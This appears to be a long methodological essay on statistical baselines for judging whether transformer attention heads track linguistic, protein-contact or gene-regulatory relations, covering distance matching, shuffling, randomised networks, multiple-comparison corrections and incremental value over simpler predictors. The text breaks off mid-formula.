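Always choosing the most common offset gives the highest top-position accuracy possible from relative position alone, apart from effects at sentence boundaries. A head that beats this baseline must be using other information, but it could be following a rule as simple as "find the next noun". A head may also follow the mechanism without beating the baseline, especially if it spreads its attention over several tokens.

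A more direct test is whether the head prefers targets to other tokens at the same distance. Researchers first use held-out text, meaning text that they don't score, to find p(d), the share of targets at each distance d. They then measure a(d), the head's average attention to tokens at that distance. If the head ignored content but kept its usual distances, its expected attention on the targets would be

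b = p(1)a(1) + p(2)a(2) + p(3)a(3) + …

In this invented example, each query can attend to 20 tokens and has one target. Head A's attention depends only on position, while head B attends more to the target than to other tokens, wherever the target is.

| Distance back | Share of targets | A: on target | A: on non-target | B: on target | B: on non-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
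| 2 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Head A's average attention on the target is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.44, and head B's is 0.30. Uniform attention would give 0.05, so their lifts over uniform are 8.8 and 6, and A looks better. Both averages are below the 0.50 that a head with all its attention on the previous token would get. Non-targets at the same distances get 0.44 from head A and 0.09 from head B. The distance-matched lifts are therefore 1.0 and 3.3, so only B attends more to targets than to non-targets at the same distances.

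If a(d) includes the targets, head B's averages at the three distances are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.10, its baseline rises to 0.168 and its lift falls to 1.8. Including the targets makes little difference when they are rare, but adjacent words in English are linked so often that it can hide much of a real preference.

A query has only one token at each distance on each side, so the matched non-targets have to come from other queries. Those queries should be of the same kind, for example verbs compared with verbs, and have a similar number of visible tokens. In BERT, tokens to the left and right need separate comparisons. For a ranking score such as AUROC, the held-out distribution p(d) can also be a baseline by itself, because it ranks every position, whereas a single offset picks out only one.

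### Do recent studies control for position?

Distance matching has been used on large models and long texts. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured induction in Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from novels. Just over half of the attention outside the sinks went to the query's own token or the 64 before it, so a comparison with uniform attention would have favoured nearby repeats. Oskin instead divided the attention on each token by the head's average at the same distance, with sinks excluded.

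| Tokens matched before the target | All heads | Head 0 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 176.3 |
| 3 or more | 4.6 | 147.0 |

The one-token row is ordinary induction. In the other rows, the tokens before the current one also match. A fixed preference for nearby tokens can't produce these lifts, and using only tokens at least 65 positions back changed them little.

Researchers can also change the target word's position. *Start Making Sense(s)* does this and also subtracts each head's attention to the previous token. In a model with 14 million parameters, two heads in the same layer stood out for attending from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as *marinated* before *lamb*. By the end of training, only one of them still passed the subtraction test. But when words such as *kind of* were inserted before the noun, that head mostly attended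 to *of*, while the other still attended to the informative word.

The two controls therefore favoured different heads. The subtraction uses an average over every token in the sentence, so a mostly positional head can pass if it attends to the previous token more strongly from nouns than from other words. Moving the target tests the positional explanation directly. In a larger model (410 million parameters), 11 of the 384 heads passed the subtraction test, and at least one of those 11 also followed the informative word when its position changed.

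The 2019 baseline is also still in use. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) studies four GPT-2 heads that earlier work had selected using Voita and colleagues' baseline and 10% margin. In the test sentences, such as *The flower by the bed is*, the wrong noun comes right before the verb, so the previous-word rule fails. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to that noun, the model still mostly favoured continuations that fit the subject.

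Distance also matters for methods that don't use attention. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) recovered grammatical links from five models' internal vectors. In all five, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Accuracy closely followed a logarithmic curve for negation and auxiliary verbs, but not for some other relations. A single distance correction for all relations would therefore be wrong for some of them.

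Not every recent study matches the positions of the tokens it compares. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) compares function words inserted at text boundaries with control tokens inserted at random positions, and lists this mismatch as a limitation. It also notes that dilution alone makes average attention fall somewhat with distance.

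Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, controlled position partly through the training data. They looked for heads that attend to function words such as *the* and *of*, and compared models trained on natural and altered English. In models trained on natural English, a few heads accounted for most of the attention to function words. This attention was more diffuse when the researchers shuffled which function word appeared where but kept the locations the same. The locations can't explain this difference, because they were identical in both versions. In another version, the researchers moved 55% of the function words, so even a head with a fixed offset could have scored differently.

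## What do shuffled attention, untrained models and corrections for many heads rule out?

Vig and colleagues studied five protein models in 2020. The best head in each model put between 44.5% and 63.2% of its high-confidence attention on contacts, against a background frequency of 1.3%. To test whether chance could produce such scores, they needed a comparable model with no information about contacts. Their first two attempts to make one failed, and the method they settled on tests less than it may seem to.

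### How the protein study tested for chance

Vig and colleagues used 5,000 proteins, cut each to at most 512 amino acids, and reported only heads with at least 100 weights above their threshold of 0.3. They compared each head's score with the background frequency using a two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two proportions by the amount it would typically vary by chance.

They were reporting the highest-scoring heads, so they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. TapeBert has 144 heads and the other models have 480 or 768. The ten highest-scoring heads in each model were still significant, with p below 0.00001.

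The z-test treats every pair as a separate piece of evidence, but contacts come in runs. Where two strands of a protein lie side by side, a contact between positions 20 and 80 often comes with one between 21 and 79. If each protein supplies k pairs and the correlation between pairs from the same protein is ρ, then N pairs carry only as much information as

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10,000 pairs from 100 proteins and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 917. Resampling whole proteins instead of pairs avoids the problem. A gap as large as 44.7% against 1.3% would survive this correction, but a gap of one or two points might not.

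For a null model, Vig and colleagues first tried a network with random weights and then one trained on shuffled protein sequences. Neither produced any attention weights above 0.3, so no score could be computed for either. This is unsurprising for the random network, because in a protein of 300 amino acids, an attention weight of 0.3 requires a logit about 4.9 above the others, and random weights rarely produce such a gap. Vig and colleagues concluded that high-confidence attention weights could not arise by chance, but that this did not test the link between attention and contacts.

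They therefore kept the trained model and afterwards shuffled the attention weights within each row. If a position gave weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0 to five positions, the shuffled row might be 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

### What row shuffling adds to the uniform baseline

If a row has n positions and m targets, the expected attention on the targets after shuffling is m/n, the same as for even attention. What shuffling adds is an estimate of how far a head with this degree of focus would stray from m/n by luck. For a row with one target, the variance of the target's weight across shuffles is

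(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ² − 1/n) / n

which is zero for even attention and largest when all the weight is on one position.

Suppose two heads both put an average of 0.02 of their attention on the target over 100 independent rows of 100 positions, where the chance value is 0.01. One head spreads each row's attention evenly over 10 positions. Shuffling its attention gives averages with a standard deviation of 0.003, so its score is 3.3 standard deviations above chance. The other head puts all its attention on one position per row. Its shuffled averages have a standard deviation of 0.010, so the same score is only one standard deviation above chance.

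Row shuffling also corrects a fault in the background frequency when the score counts only large weights. The rows with large weights may not be typical, but after shuffling, each large weight lands on a target with probability m/n for *its own row*. Vig and colleagues' results for individual amino acids show how much this can matter. For each of the 20 amino acids, they found the TapeBert head that attended to it most, before and after shuffling. The results for four of them are below.

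| Amino acid | Share of all positions | Best head | Best head after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 4.6% | 98.3% | 7.6% |
| Cysteine | 1.3% | 83.2% | 9.3% |
| Leucine | 9.4% | 44.1% | 13.9% |
| Glutamine | 3.8% | 7.1% | 9.2% |

The best shuffled head beat the background frequency for all 20 amino acids, typically by a factor of about 1.9. Some of this comes from picking the best of 144 heads. For cysteine the factor is 7, which is too large to be chance with at least 100 weights. It is probably this high because the head's large weights occur mostly in cysteine-rich proteins, and shuffling within a row keeps them in the same proteins.

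Glutamine is the only amino acid for which shuffling reversed the result. The best real head passed the z-test against the background frequency, with p below 0.00001 after the Bonferroni correction, but the best shuffled head scored higher. A very small p-value against the background frequency therefore does not show that a head does better than shuffled attention.

### What row shuffling leaves open

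Shuffling a row moves attention to any distance with equal probability. Amino acids that are close in the chain are more likely to touch than distant ones, so a head that always attended seven positions back could score higher than its shuffled version without any information about the fold. A better null for distance would pair each protein's attention with the contact map of another protein of the same length. This keeps the usual distances between touching amino acids and the runs of neighbouring contacts, but breaks the link between the attention and the protein's own contacts.

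Some positions also attract attention from everywhere. An amino acid buried in the core of a protein has many neighbours, so a head that favoured the kinds of amino acid found there would score above chance on contacts. Row shuffling removes this habit from the null model and so credits the head for it. Contact researchers often apply the average-product correction, which subtracts from each pair the value that its row and column averages predict:

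corrected value = Aᵢⱼ − (average of row i × average of column j) / overall average

Targets can also overlap. The TapeBert head that gives 83.2% of its high-confidence attention to cysteine also gives 64% to positions that undergo chemical modification, which make up 0.8% of all positions, and 49% to binding sites, which make up 4.8%. Cysteines often bind metals and form chemical bonds with one another, so a single preference for cysteine might account for much of all three scores, even though each would pass a row-shuffling test.

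Attention sinks need separate treatment because shuffling a row that includes one moves its large weight onto an ordinary position, which gives the null model a focus that the real head never had. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), which tests whether heads attend to a prefix placed before the text, avoids this by leaving the first token and the query's own position out of the shuffle. The shuffle still treats the remaining positions as interchangeable, so a head that favours early tokens in general could pass the test.

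### Why protein researchers score the top L pairs

The share of amino acid pairs that are in contact is lower in a long protein than in a short one. Each amino acid has room for only a few neighbours, so the number of contacts grows roughly with the length L, while the number of pairs grows with L². If a protein has about 2L contacts, the share is about 4/L, or 4% for 100 amino acids and 0.8% for 500.

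Pooling proteins of different lengths can therefore give the wrong baseline. Across these two proteins, 0.93% of pairs are contacts, because the long protein supplies nearly all the pairs. But if a head had equal numbers of high-confidence pairs in each protein, 2.4% of them would be contacts by chance. A fixed threshold tends to overrepresent short proteins in this way, because attention weights shrink as sequences get longer and fewer of them exceed 0.3.

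The usual alternative is precision at L, the share of a protein's L highest-scoring pairs that are contacts. Stricter versions use the top L/2 or L/5. The number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of contacts, so a perfect score is possible at any length. The precision expected by chance still falls as 4/L, so each length needs its own baseline. Ranking would also have made it possible to score the two failed null models, because every network has a top L pairs, however small their weights.

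Vig and colleagues used precision at L/5 only for the classifiers they trained on attention weights and internal vectors. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) applied precision at L/2 to the attention itself, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart to exclude the easy local contacts. Thorstenson used 10 proteins to choose the 10 best heads of the protein model ESM-2-650M, averaged their attention, and scored the result on 29 other proteins. None of the 29 was in the public database when the model was trained, and none closely resembled a sequence in a large reference collection.

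The averaged heads scored 0.459 on the newer proteins and about 0.78 on an older benchmark that probably overlaps with the model's training data. Thorstenson treats this difference as an upper limit on the effect of familiar proteins, because the newer ones may also be harder. The two benchmarks also measure the 8-angstrom distance between different atoms, which could explain part of the difference. Row shuffling could not have detected an effect of familiarity, since it tests whether attention matches contacts in the proteins provided, not whether the match extends to unfamiliar ones. Some of Vig and colleagues' test proteins may have been in their models' training data.

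### Testing against randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and proposes running the whole analysis again on randomised networks. If B randomised networks produce scores and the real one scores T, then

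p = (1 + number of randomised scores that are at least T) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of p keeps the false-positive rate at or below its nominal level for any B. The smallest possible p is then 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

The conclusion depends on what the randomisation keeps. The table combines the paper's list with the shuffles of attention and of inputs.

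| Randomisation | What it keeps | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each row of attention | The sharpness of each row | Large weights fall on targets more often than on random positions |
| Shuffle the labels | The model and its attention | Attention and labels are related |
| Shuffle the input tokens | The trained model and the mix of tokens | The score depends on how the tokens are arranged |
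| Randomise all weights | The architecture and the tokens | Training contributes to the score |
| Randomise the layers but not the embeddings | The trained vectors for single tokens | Training of the layers contributes |
| Randomise one layer | All the other layers | Training of that layer contributes |
| Rotate the internal vectors | Their lengths and the angles between them | The result depends on particular directions |
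| Use an early training checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Later training contributes |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses untrained models as a baseline for probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised BERTs. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it.

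A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The share fell to about 38% after the random layers, and the final trained layers scored clearly higher than the random ones. If the trained layers had been compared only with guessing, they would have been credited with geographic information that the embeddings already contained.

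Attention is often different, because an untrained head spreads its weights almost evenly and is unlikely to match a specific target. An untrained BERT scored below a fixed-offset baseline on nearly every grammatical relation. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes four GPT-2 heads that attend strongly to earlier copies of a token and reports that a random network of the same design has no such heads. This is good evidence that the behavior is learned, but it doesn't show which rule the heads learned.

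### When an untrained model does well

Untrained attention can still agree surprisingly well with a property of whole words. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded how long people spent on each word of 800 passages while reading to answer a question. They then predicted these times from the attention of BERT and two similar models, using a linear regression to combine each word's 144 attention weights, one per head. They tested the regression on passages or words left out of the fit, using five-fold cross-validation.

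The correlation between predicted and actual reading times was about 0.5 (25% of variance explained) for models trained on general text and about 0.3 (9%) for models with random weights. Without the random-weight baseline, a reader would probably credit the whole 0.5 to training.

One likely reason is that the models split long words into several tokens, and Zou and colleagues added up the attention on each word's tokens. Attention spread evenly across tokens therefore gives more weight to long words, which people also take longer to read. The link between attention and reading time is real, but it doesn't require training.

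Zou and colleagues also shuffled the reading times among the words of each passage 500 times, and the untrained models scored significantly above this baseline. Shuffling breaks the link between reading time and word length along with every other link, so the comparison can't show which link produced the score. After Zou and colleagues removed the effects of word length, frequency, predictability and position on the page, the trained models still predicted the remaining variation with a correlation of about 0.3. This result is better evidence of a link beyond word length than either the shuffle or the raw correlation of 0.5.

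The correlation also depends on the fitted regression. In models further trained on the reading task, a plain average of the 144 heads gave a correlation of only 0.3. Researchers comparing trained and untrained models have to refit the regression for both, because fitting 144 weights can extract useful patterns from either.

### Shuffling the input

An untrained model changes everything at once. Scrambling the input and running it through the *trained* model is a more selective test, and Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, developed a version for image models. They make a scrambled image by drawing its pixels at random from the original, with replacement, or from a bell curve with the same average colour and spread. The model's attention on this image gives a null distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each real weight a becomes

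z = (a − μ) / σ

An attention weight's p-value is the share of null weights above it. Chung and Laletin also estimate a local false discovery rate, the probability that a weight of a given size came from the null distribution, and set weights that look like noise to zero. When they pasted squares of random pixels into photographs, the method cut the attention on the squares to about a tenth of its original level. The main test used only squares whose attention was already close to the null average, but squares with higher attention gave similar results.

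They usually used a single scrambled image, which still supplies a null weight for every patch. But those weights all come from the same random draw, and pooling them gives every patch the same μ and σ. If the model always attends to the centre of an image, central patches will look significant even in noise. Estimating a separate μ for each position from many scrambled images would correct for this.

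The same approach could solve the distance problem in proteins. Researchers would shuffle a protein's amino acids, run the trained model again, and score the new attention against the original contact map. A head that always attends seven positions back would get the same score as before, so its apparent advantage over the baseline would disappear. However, a shuffled protein is unlike anything in the training data, so the head may send its attention to a sink, which would make the null score too low.

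### How high is the best of many useless heads?

If 144 heads each make 100 independent guesses with a 10% chance of being right, any one head will average 10%, but the best of them will average between 18% and 19%, even though none has any skill. With 5,120 heads, as in Llama-3.1-70B, the best would average 22.5%. Using more data reduces this inflation more than testing fewer heads does. With 1,000 guesses each, the best of 144 heads would average about 12.6%.

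Real heads are not independent, and similar heads give fewer separate chances for a lucky score. But researchers often also try several relations, thresholds and text samples, and each choice adds chances. Selection could not plausibly turn 1.3% into 44.7%, so it does not explain the protein results. It might explain a head that scores 17% against a 10% baseline.

A head chosen in advance needs 16 correct guesses out of 100 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads lowers the threshold to 0.05/144, or 0.00035, which raises the requirement to 22 correct guesses. The correction guards against false claims of significance but doesn't adjust the best head's score. If that head has a true accuracy of 20% and scored 24% partly by luck, the published figure will still be 24%.

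Correcting for many heads also requires more randomised networks, because the number of networks limits how small p can be. Testing each of 144 heads at a threshold of 0.00035 would take at least 2,879 networks. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, met the same limit with 12 tests. They used 12 scores, each based on attention to the relevant region, to rank the heads of a model that answers questions about images. They compared the top 100 heads from each ranking with random sets from the same layers, and used a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the 12 p-values by 12, the next by 11, and so on.

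With 20 random sets, p can't go below 0.048, and the correction multiplies that by 12 to give 0.57, so even the strongest result could not have passed. For two of the rankings, Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets, and the ranked heads beat all 250 on a test of whether the model needs a given set of heads. The corrected p-value was still only 0.048, although the effect was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Here the p-value mostly reflects the number of random sets, so the standard deviations describe the effect far better.

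A single random set of heads is an even less reliable control. Kadir and Sonntag also measured how much the model's answer changed when they redirected a set of heads from a wrong region of the image to the right one. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a study that used only one could have got a baseline anywhere in that range.

### Selecting on one set and scoring on another

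The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate for the best head is to choose it on one set of examples and score it on another. In the example with 144 useless heads, the chosen head's score would drop back to 10% on average. Thorstenson's protein scores come from this kind of split, and 10 proteins were enough to choose the heads.

The two sets have to contain different examples, and using separate batches doesn't guarantee this. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use prompts that are long strings of repeated symbols, with separate batches for selecting heads and evaluating them. But three of their four ways of ordering the symbols allow only one prompt for each symbol count, so for those orderings both batches contain the same prompts. Li and colleagues point this out, and also test the chosen heads on symbol counts not used in the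 selection.

Their paper includes a bound that helps to judge how many examples a selection needs. If H heads each have a score averaged over n independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ every average is within

ν √(2 log(2H/δ) / n)

of its true value, where ν measures how much the score varies between examples. If the gap between the last selected head and the first rejected one is more than twice this amount, the selection is exactly right. For scores between 0 and 1, ν is at most 0.5. With 144 heads, 100 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.21, so only a gap above 0.42 would guarantee the right list. This is cautious, but it shows how the error grows. Going from 144 heads to 5,120 widens the bound by only 19%, while using four times as many examples halves it.

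A selection of heads can be stable and still be wrong. When Kadir and Sonntag split their data at random, the two halves agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. But a median of 49 heads stayed on the list when they kept the same data and changed only which tokens' attention they measured. More data would not settle which of those lists contains the heads that matter.

### Shuffling through the whole selection

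Researchers who can't spare a separate set can include the selection in the null model. They shuffle the labels, score all the heads, keep only the best score, and repeat this perhaps 999 times. They then compare the real best score with the 999 best scores from the shuffles. This accounts for similar heads, because each shuffle scores the same heads with the same overlaps. It also needs far fewer repeats than testing each head separately, since 19 are enough for a p-value of 0.05.

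*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this comparison of maxima to learned features instead of heads. The researchers compared average activations between two groups of texts. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation made the shuffled results look larger than the real ones, because under random labels the standard deviation was mostly noise. They therefore used the raw difference.

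A shuffle test has to repeat, on the shuffled data, every choice that could have raised the real score. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that the four heads of Gemma 4 31B that mattered most when switched off were all among the top 38 of 192 heads on a text-copying score. The chance of this is 0.0013 if the scores are unrelated to the heads' importance. Letting the shuffled data use the best of three cutoffs raised this probability to 0.0037, and also letting them use the best of three different scores raised it to 0.0133, ten times the original value. The result is still significant, but shuffling scores across all 192 heads ignores the fact that three of the four heads are in the same layer. Bayram's shuffles within layers showed how much that can matter.

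If researchers shuffle only after selecting heads, almost any selected group will pass the test. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, the four GPT-2 heads gave repeated tokens at least 79 times their baseline attention on average, and none of 10,000 random groups of four heads did as well. But there are about 17 million ways to choose four heads from 144, so 10,000 random groups will almost never match the four highest scorers, even if every score is noise. The factor of 79 is strong evidence by itself, and the p-value from the random groups adds nothing to it.

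## Does attention beat simpler predictors of the same relations?

Shuffled attention and random networks contain almost no information about the relation under study, so they are easy to beat. A biologist who wants to know which genes regulate which others could use a transformer's attention, but could also measure how strongly the activity of each pair of genes is correlated. If attention predicts regulation no better than this correlation does, it may only reflect the same pattern.

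An even simpler predictor ignores one of the two genes. Some genes respond to almost any disturbance in a cell, so a list of them is a decent guess at what gene A affects, whatever gene A is. An attention score that favours these genes will therefore appear to carry information about gene A's targets.

Researchers can check for this by measuring incremental value. They fit one predictor to the simple features and another to the same features plus attention, then compare the two on data left out of the fit:

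incremental value = AUROC(simple features + attention) − AUROC(simple features)

Attention can score far above chance and still have zero incremental value over a simple feature. If their errors differ, attention can improve on the feature's predictions when the two are combined, even if it scores lower alone.

### Predicting which genes respond

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of single cells. Each token represents a gene. Averaging the attention from one gene to another over a layer's heads and over many cells gives one score for each ordered pair of genes.

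The main test used CRISPRi, which turns down one gene at a time. For each gene turned down, the test measured how well each score separated the genes whose activity then changed from those whose activity didn't. Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's attention with the correlation between the gene turned down and the other gene, and with three features of the other gene alone: its variance, its mean expression and its dropout rate (the share of cells in which the experiment doesn't detect it). The AUROCs below are for K562, a leukaemia cell line, and RPE1, a line of retinal cells.

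| Predictor | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mean expression | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The K562 attention score comes from layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen in advance using brain tissue. Layer 15 did slightly better (0.743) but still scored far below variance. In a smaller experiment that turned genes up instead of down, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

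Attention clearly beat correlation in RPE1, but it added nothing to the gene-level features there either. Its advantage over correlation probably comes from tracking those features more closely. A study that compared only attention and correlation in RPE1 would have reported a success.

Variance probably predicts so well because the experiment counts a gene as changed only if its activity shifts by more than a set amount. Highly variable genes exceed that amount more easily, largely regardless of which gene the researchers turned down.

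The K562 result is based on 559,720 gene pairs, and Kendiukhov always tested on perturbations that the predictor hadn't seen. Leaving out the responding genes as well, or replacing logistic regression with decision trees, made little difference. The largest gain in the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.009, a relative improvement of less than 4%.

Kendiukhov also matched each gene that changed with five that didn't but had a similar mean, variance and dropout rate. In the matched data, attention still scored 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1, but adding it to the gene-level features didn't help. The matching was therefore probably imperfect, and the scores probably reflect the remaining differences between the genes rather than information found only in attention.

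### Recovering known regulatory links

Attention looks better than correlation when the targets are known regulatory links, such as those in TRRUST, a database compiled from the scientific literature. In K562 cells, attention in Geneformer's layer 15 scored 0.750 against TRRUST, compared with 0.649 for correlation. However, layer 15 was the best of 18 layers, and only 175 TRRUST links involved the genes tested.

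To measure how much of this agreement reflects single genes, Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from the genes' expression features and kept only the part the features couldn't explain. In layer 13, this reduced the AUROC against TRRUST from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of the score above chance. Correlation barely fell, from 0.63 to 0.62.

Controlling for correlation instead left 97% of attention's association with TRRUST links intact. These two results fit poorly with the claim in the preprint's title that attention captures co-expression. Attention overlaps much more with properties of single genes than with the correlation between them, and the supplement restates the claim along these lines.

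TRRUST also lists more targets for well-studied regulators, so a score that ranks their pairs highly does well even if it doesn't distinguish one target from another. When Kendiukhov shuffled the TRRUST links but kept the number of links for each gene, attention still scored 0.63, only slightly below its score of 0.66 on the real links.

In brain tissue, no method did well. Kendiukhov took 500 cells and the 500 most variable genes and obtained these AUROCs:

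- mutual information, a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relations: 0.518
- Spearman correlation: 0.521
- GENIE3, which uses decision trees to predict each gene's activity from other genes: 0.523
- attention: 0.524
- GRNBoost2, a faster relative of GENIE3: 0.526

Attention ties with the specialised methods, but at a level where a tie means little. Kendiukhov warns that the reference databases may be limiting the scores, because they record links from many tissues and the brain may not use most of those links. In separate tests on brain tissue, scGPT and a small version of Geneformer scored between 0.47 and 0.50 against DoRothEA.

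However, the databases can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over layers also hid much of the agreement. In another sample of 497 brain cells, the larger Geneformer scored 0.543 against TRRUST when Kendiukhov averaged all its layers, but 0.694 in layer 13 alone. Picking the best of 18 layers inflates the second score somewhat, but the same layer scored 0.708 in K562, so luck is unlikely to account for most of the increase.

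### Does grouping similar cells help?

Going from 200 to 1,000 kidney cells lowered the F1 score of scGPT's attention in all nine runs but raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.93. F1 combines precision and the share of links found.

The F1 score was almost useless here. Kendiukhov kept the top 100 targets for each of 1,930 genes, giving 193,000 predicted links, but TRRUST contained only 51 links among those genes. Even a method that found all 51 would have an F1 of 2 × 51 / (193,000 + 51), or about 0.0005.

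Kendiukhov attributed the decline to mixing cell types and proposed Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI) as a remedy. CSSI groups similar cells, scores each pair of genes within each group and, in its main version, keeps the highest score. Grouping the cells at random didn't raise the scores, so taking the highest of several values doesn't produce a gain by itself.

In the preprint's headline result, CSSI improves the recovery of TRRUST links in brain tissue by a factor of up to 1.85. The same factor appears in the supplement for a simulation with 600 cells in six states, where F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. The gains on Geneformer's real attention in brain cells were much smaller. The largest was 0.06 AUROC, in a layer that started near chance, and the average over 18 layers was about 0.015, even with the best version of CSSI chosen separately for each layer. Layer 13, the best layer,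 didn't improve.

### What the journal version changed

The journal version of the study, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), makes the narrower claim that attention adds nothing to gene-level features for predicting which genes respond to a perturbation. It treats recovering known links as a separate task. Failing at one task doesn't imply failing at the other, because a real link can have little measurable effect if the cell compensates for the change.

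The journal version also checks that the incremental-value test could have found a signal. In simulated data with 20 regulators and known targets, adding a pairwise score raised AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. This was an easy test, because Kendiukhov had rescaled the simulated genes so that variance carried no information. An increase of 0.52 is possible only if the gene-level features started at 0.48 or lower. In the real data they started at 0.895, and the simulation doesn't establish whether the test would detect a weak pairwise signal above that baseline.

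A second check used nine real regulators with at least four known targets each. Attention in layer 13 ranked the targets above other genes for all nine, with an average AUROC of 0.654. However, this check compared attention with chance, not with the gene-level features.

### Twenty-eight shared genes

*Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for K562 cells. The model has about 21 million parameters and covers 2,361 genes. Ota trained it on cells in which CRISPRi had turned down one gene or regulatory site, but left out all cells in which the target was GFI1B, a gene that regulates many others. Ota then ranked the 2,361 genes by the attention they received from GFI1B, and again by how much they changed when experimenters turned GFI1B down. The two top-100 lists shared 28 genes.

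If the lists were unrelated, each gene on the first would have a 100/2,361 chance of being on the second. The expected overlap is therefore

100 × 100 / 2,361 = 4.24

and 28 is 6.6 times that. The standard deviation of the overlap is about 2, so 28 is about 12 standard deviations above the expected number, and Ota reports p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

This rules out luck only if every gene is equally likely to appear on each list. Kendiukhov's results for the same cell line suggest otherwise, since highly variable genes are much more likely to respond to a perturbation. Attention to them could also be higher, because the model receives each gene's expression level as input. If both lists were random draws from the same 357 genes, or 15% of the total, the expected overlap would be 100 × 100 / 357, or 28, which could explain the whole result without any information about GFI1B. A real bias is unlikely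 to be that strict, but the calculation can't show how much of the overlap it explains.

A simple check would be to compare GFI1B's attention list with the genes that respond to a different perturbation. If the overlap stayed near 28, it would not be specific to GFI1B. Another would be to compare the attention list with random genes that have the same mean, variance and dropout rate. Ota reports neither comparison for this overlap. Experimental noise, by contrast, would lower the overlap. Only 56% of GFI1B's distant targets replicated in an independent dataset, so even a perfect predictor would miss some of the 100.

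Ota also treats the model's accuracy as evidence that it learned real regulation. For the five genes left out of training, the predicted and measured average changes had a mean correlation of 0.84. But the model receives the perturbed cell's expression as input and predicts how far each gene's expression is from its average in unperturbed cells. Because that average is constant for each gene, a predictor could get close to the answer by subtracting it from the input, without any information about which genes regulate which.

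The model's attention from genes to DNA needs a similar comparison. On average, the 10% of DNA positions with the most attention contained 77% of the binding sites for CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA. This is 7.7 times the expected share, and the maximum is 10. But the DNA vectors come from Enformer, an earlier model trained to predict this kind of signal. Ota argues that the later layers transform these vectors substantially. A score computed from Enformer's vectors alone would show how much those layers add.

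### Information outside the attention weights

As with protein contacts, a model's internal vectors may hold information that its attention weights don't show. In *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared scGPT's gene vectors, on the theory that a regulator and its target should have similar ones. The AUROCs below measure how well the predictors separate TRRUST links from other pairs. Each column adds a predictor to those in the column before.

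| Tissue | Gene-level features | Plus correlation and GENIE3 | Plus vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.625 |
| Immune | 0.649 | 0.670 | 0.698 |
| Lung | 0.575 | 0.576 | 0.604 |
| Lung, second dataset | 0.581 | 0.588 | 0.611 |

Adding vector similarity therefore improves every simpler predictor in the table. The gain remained when either the regulators or the targets in the test set were new to the classifier. When both were new, it fell to 0.003 or less, so the method can help rank links that include a familiar gene but not links between two new ones.

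The two studies don't directly support the conclusion that the vectors contain regulatory information that attention lacks, because the incremental-value test for attention used perturbation data and the one for vectors used TRRUST.

Time series provide a clearer case of a model succeeding by a route other than attention. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to predict the next values of several variables from their past. They proved that an earlier value x is a direct cause of a later value y exactly when

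E[(∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x)²] > 0

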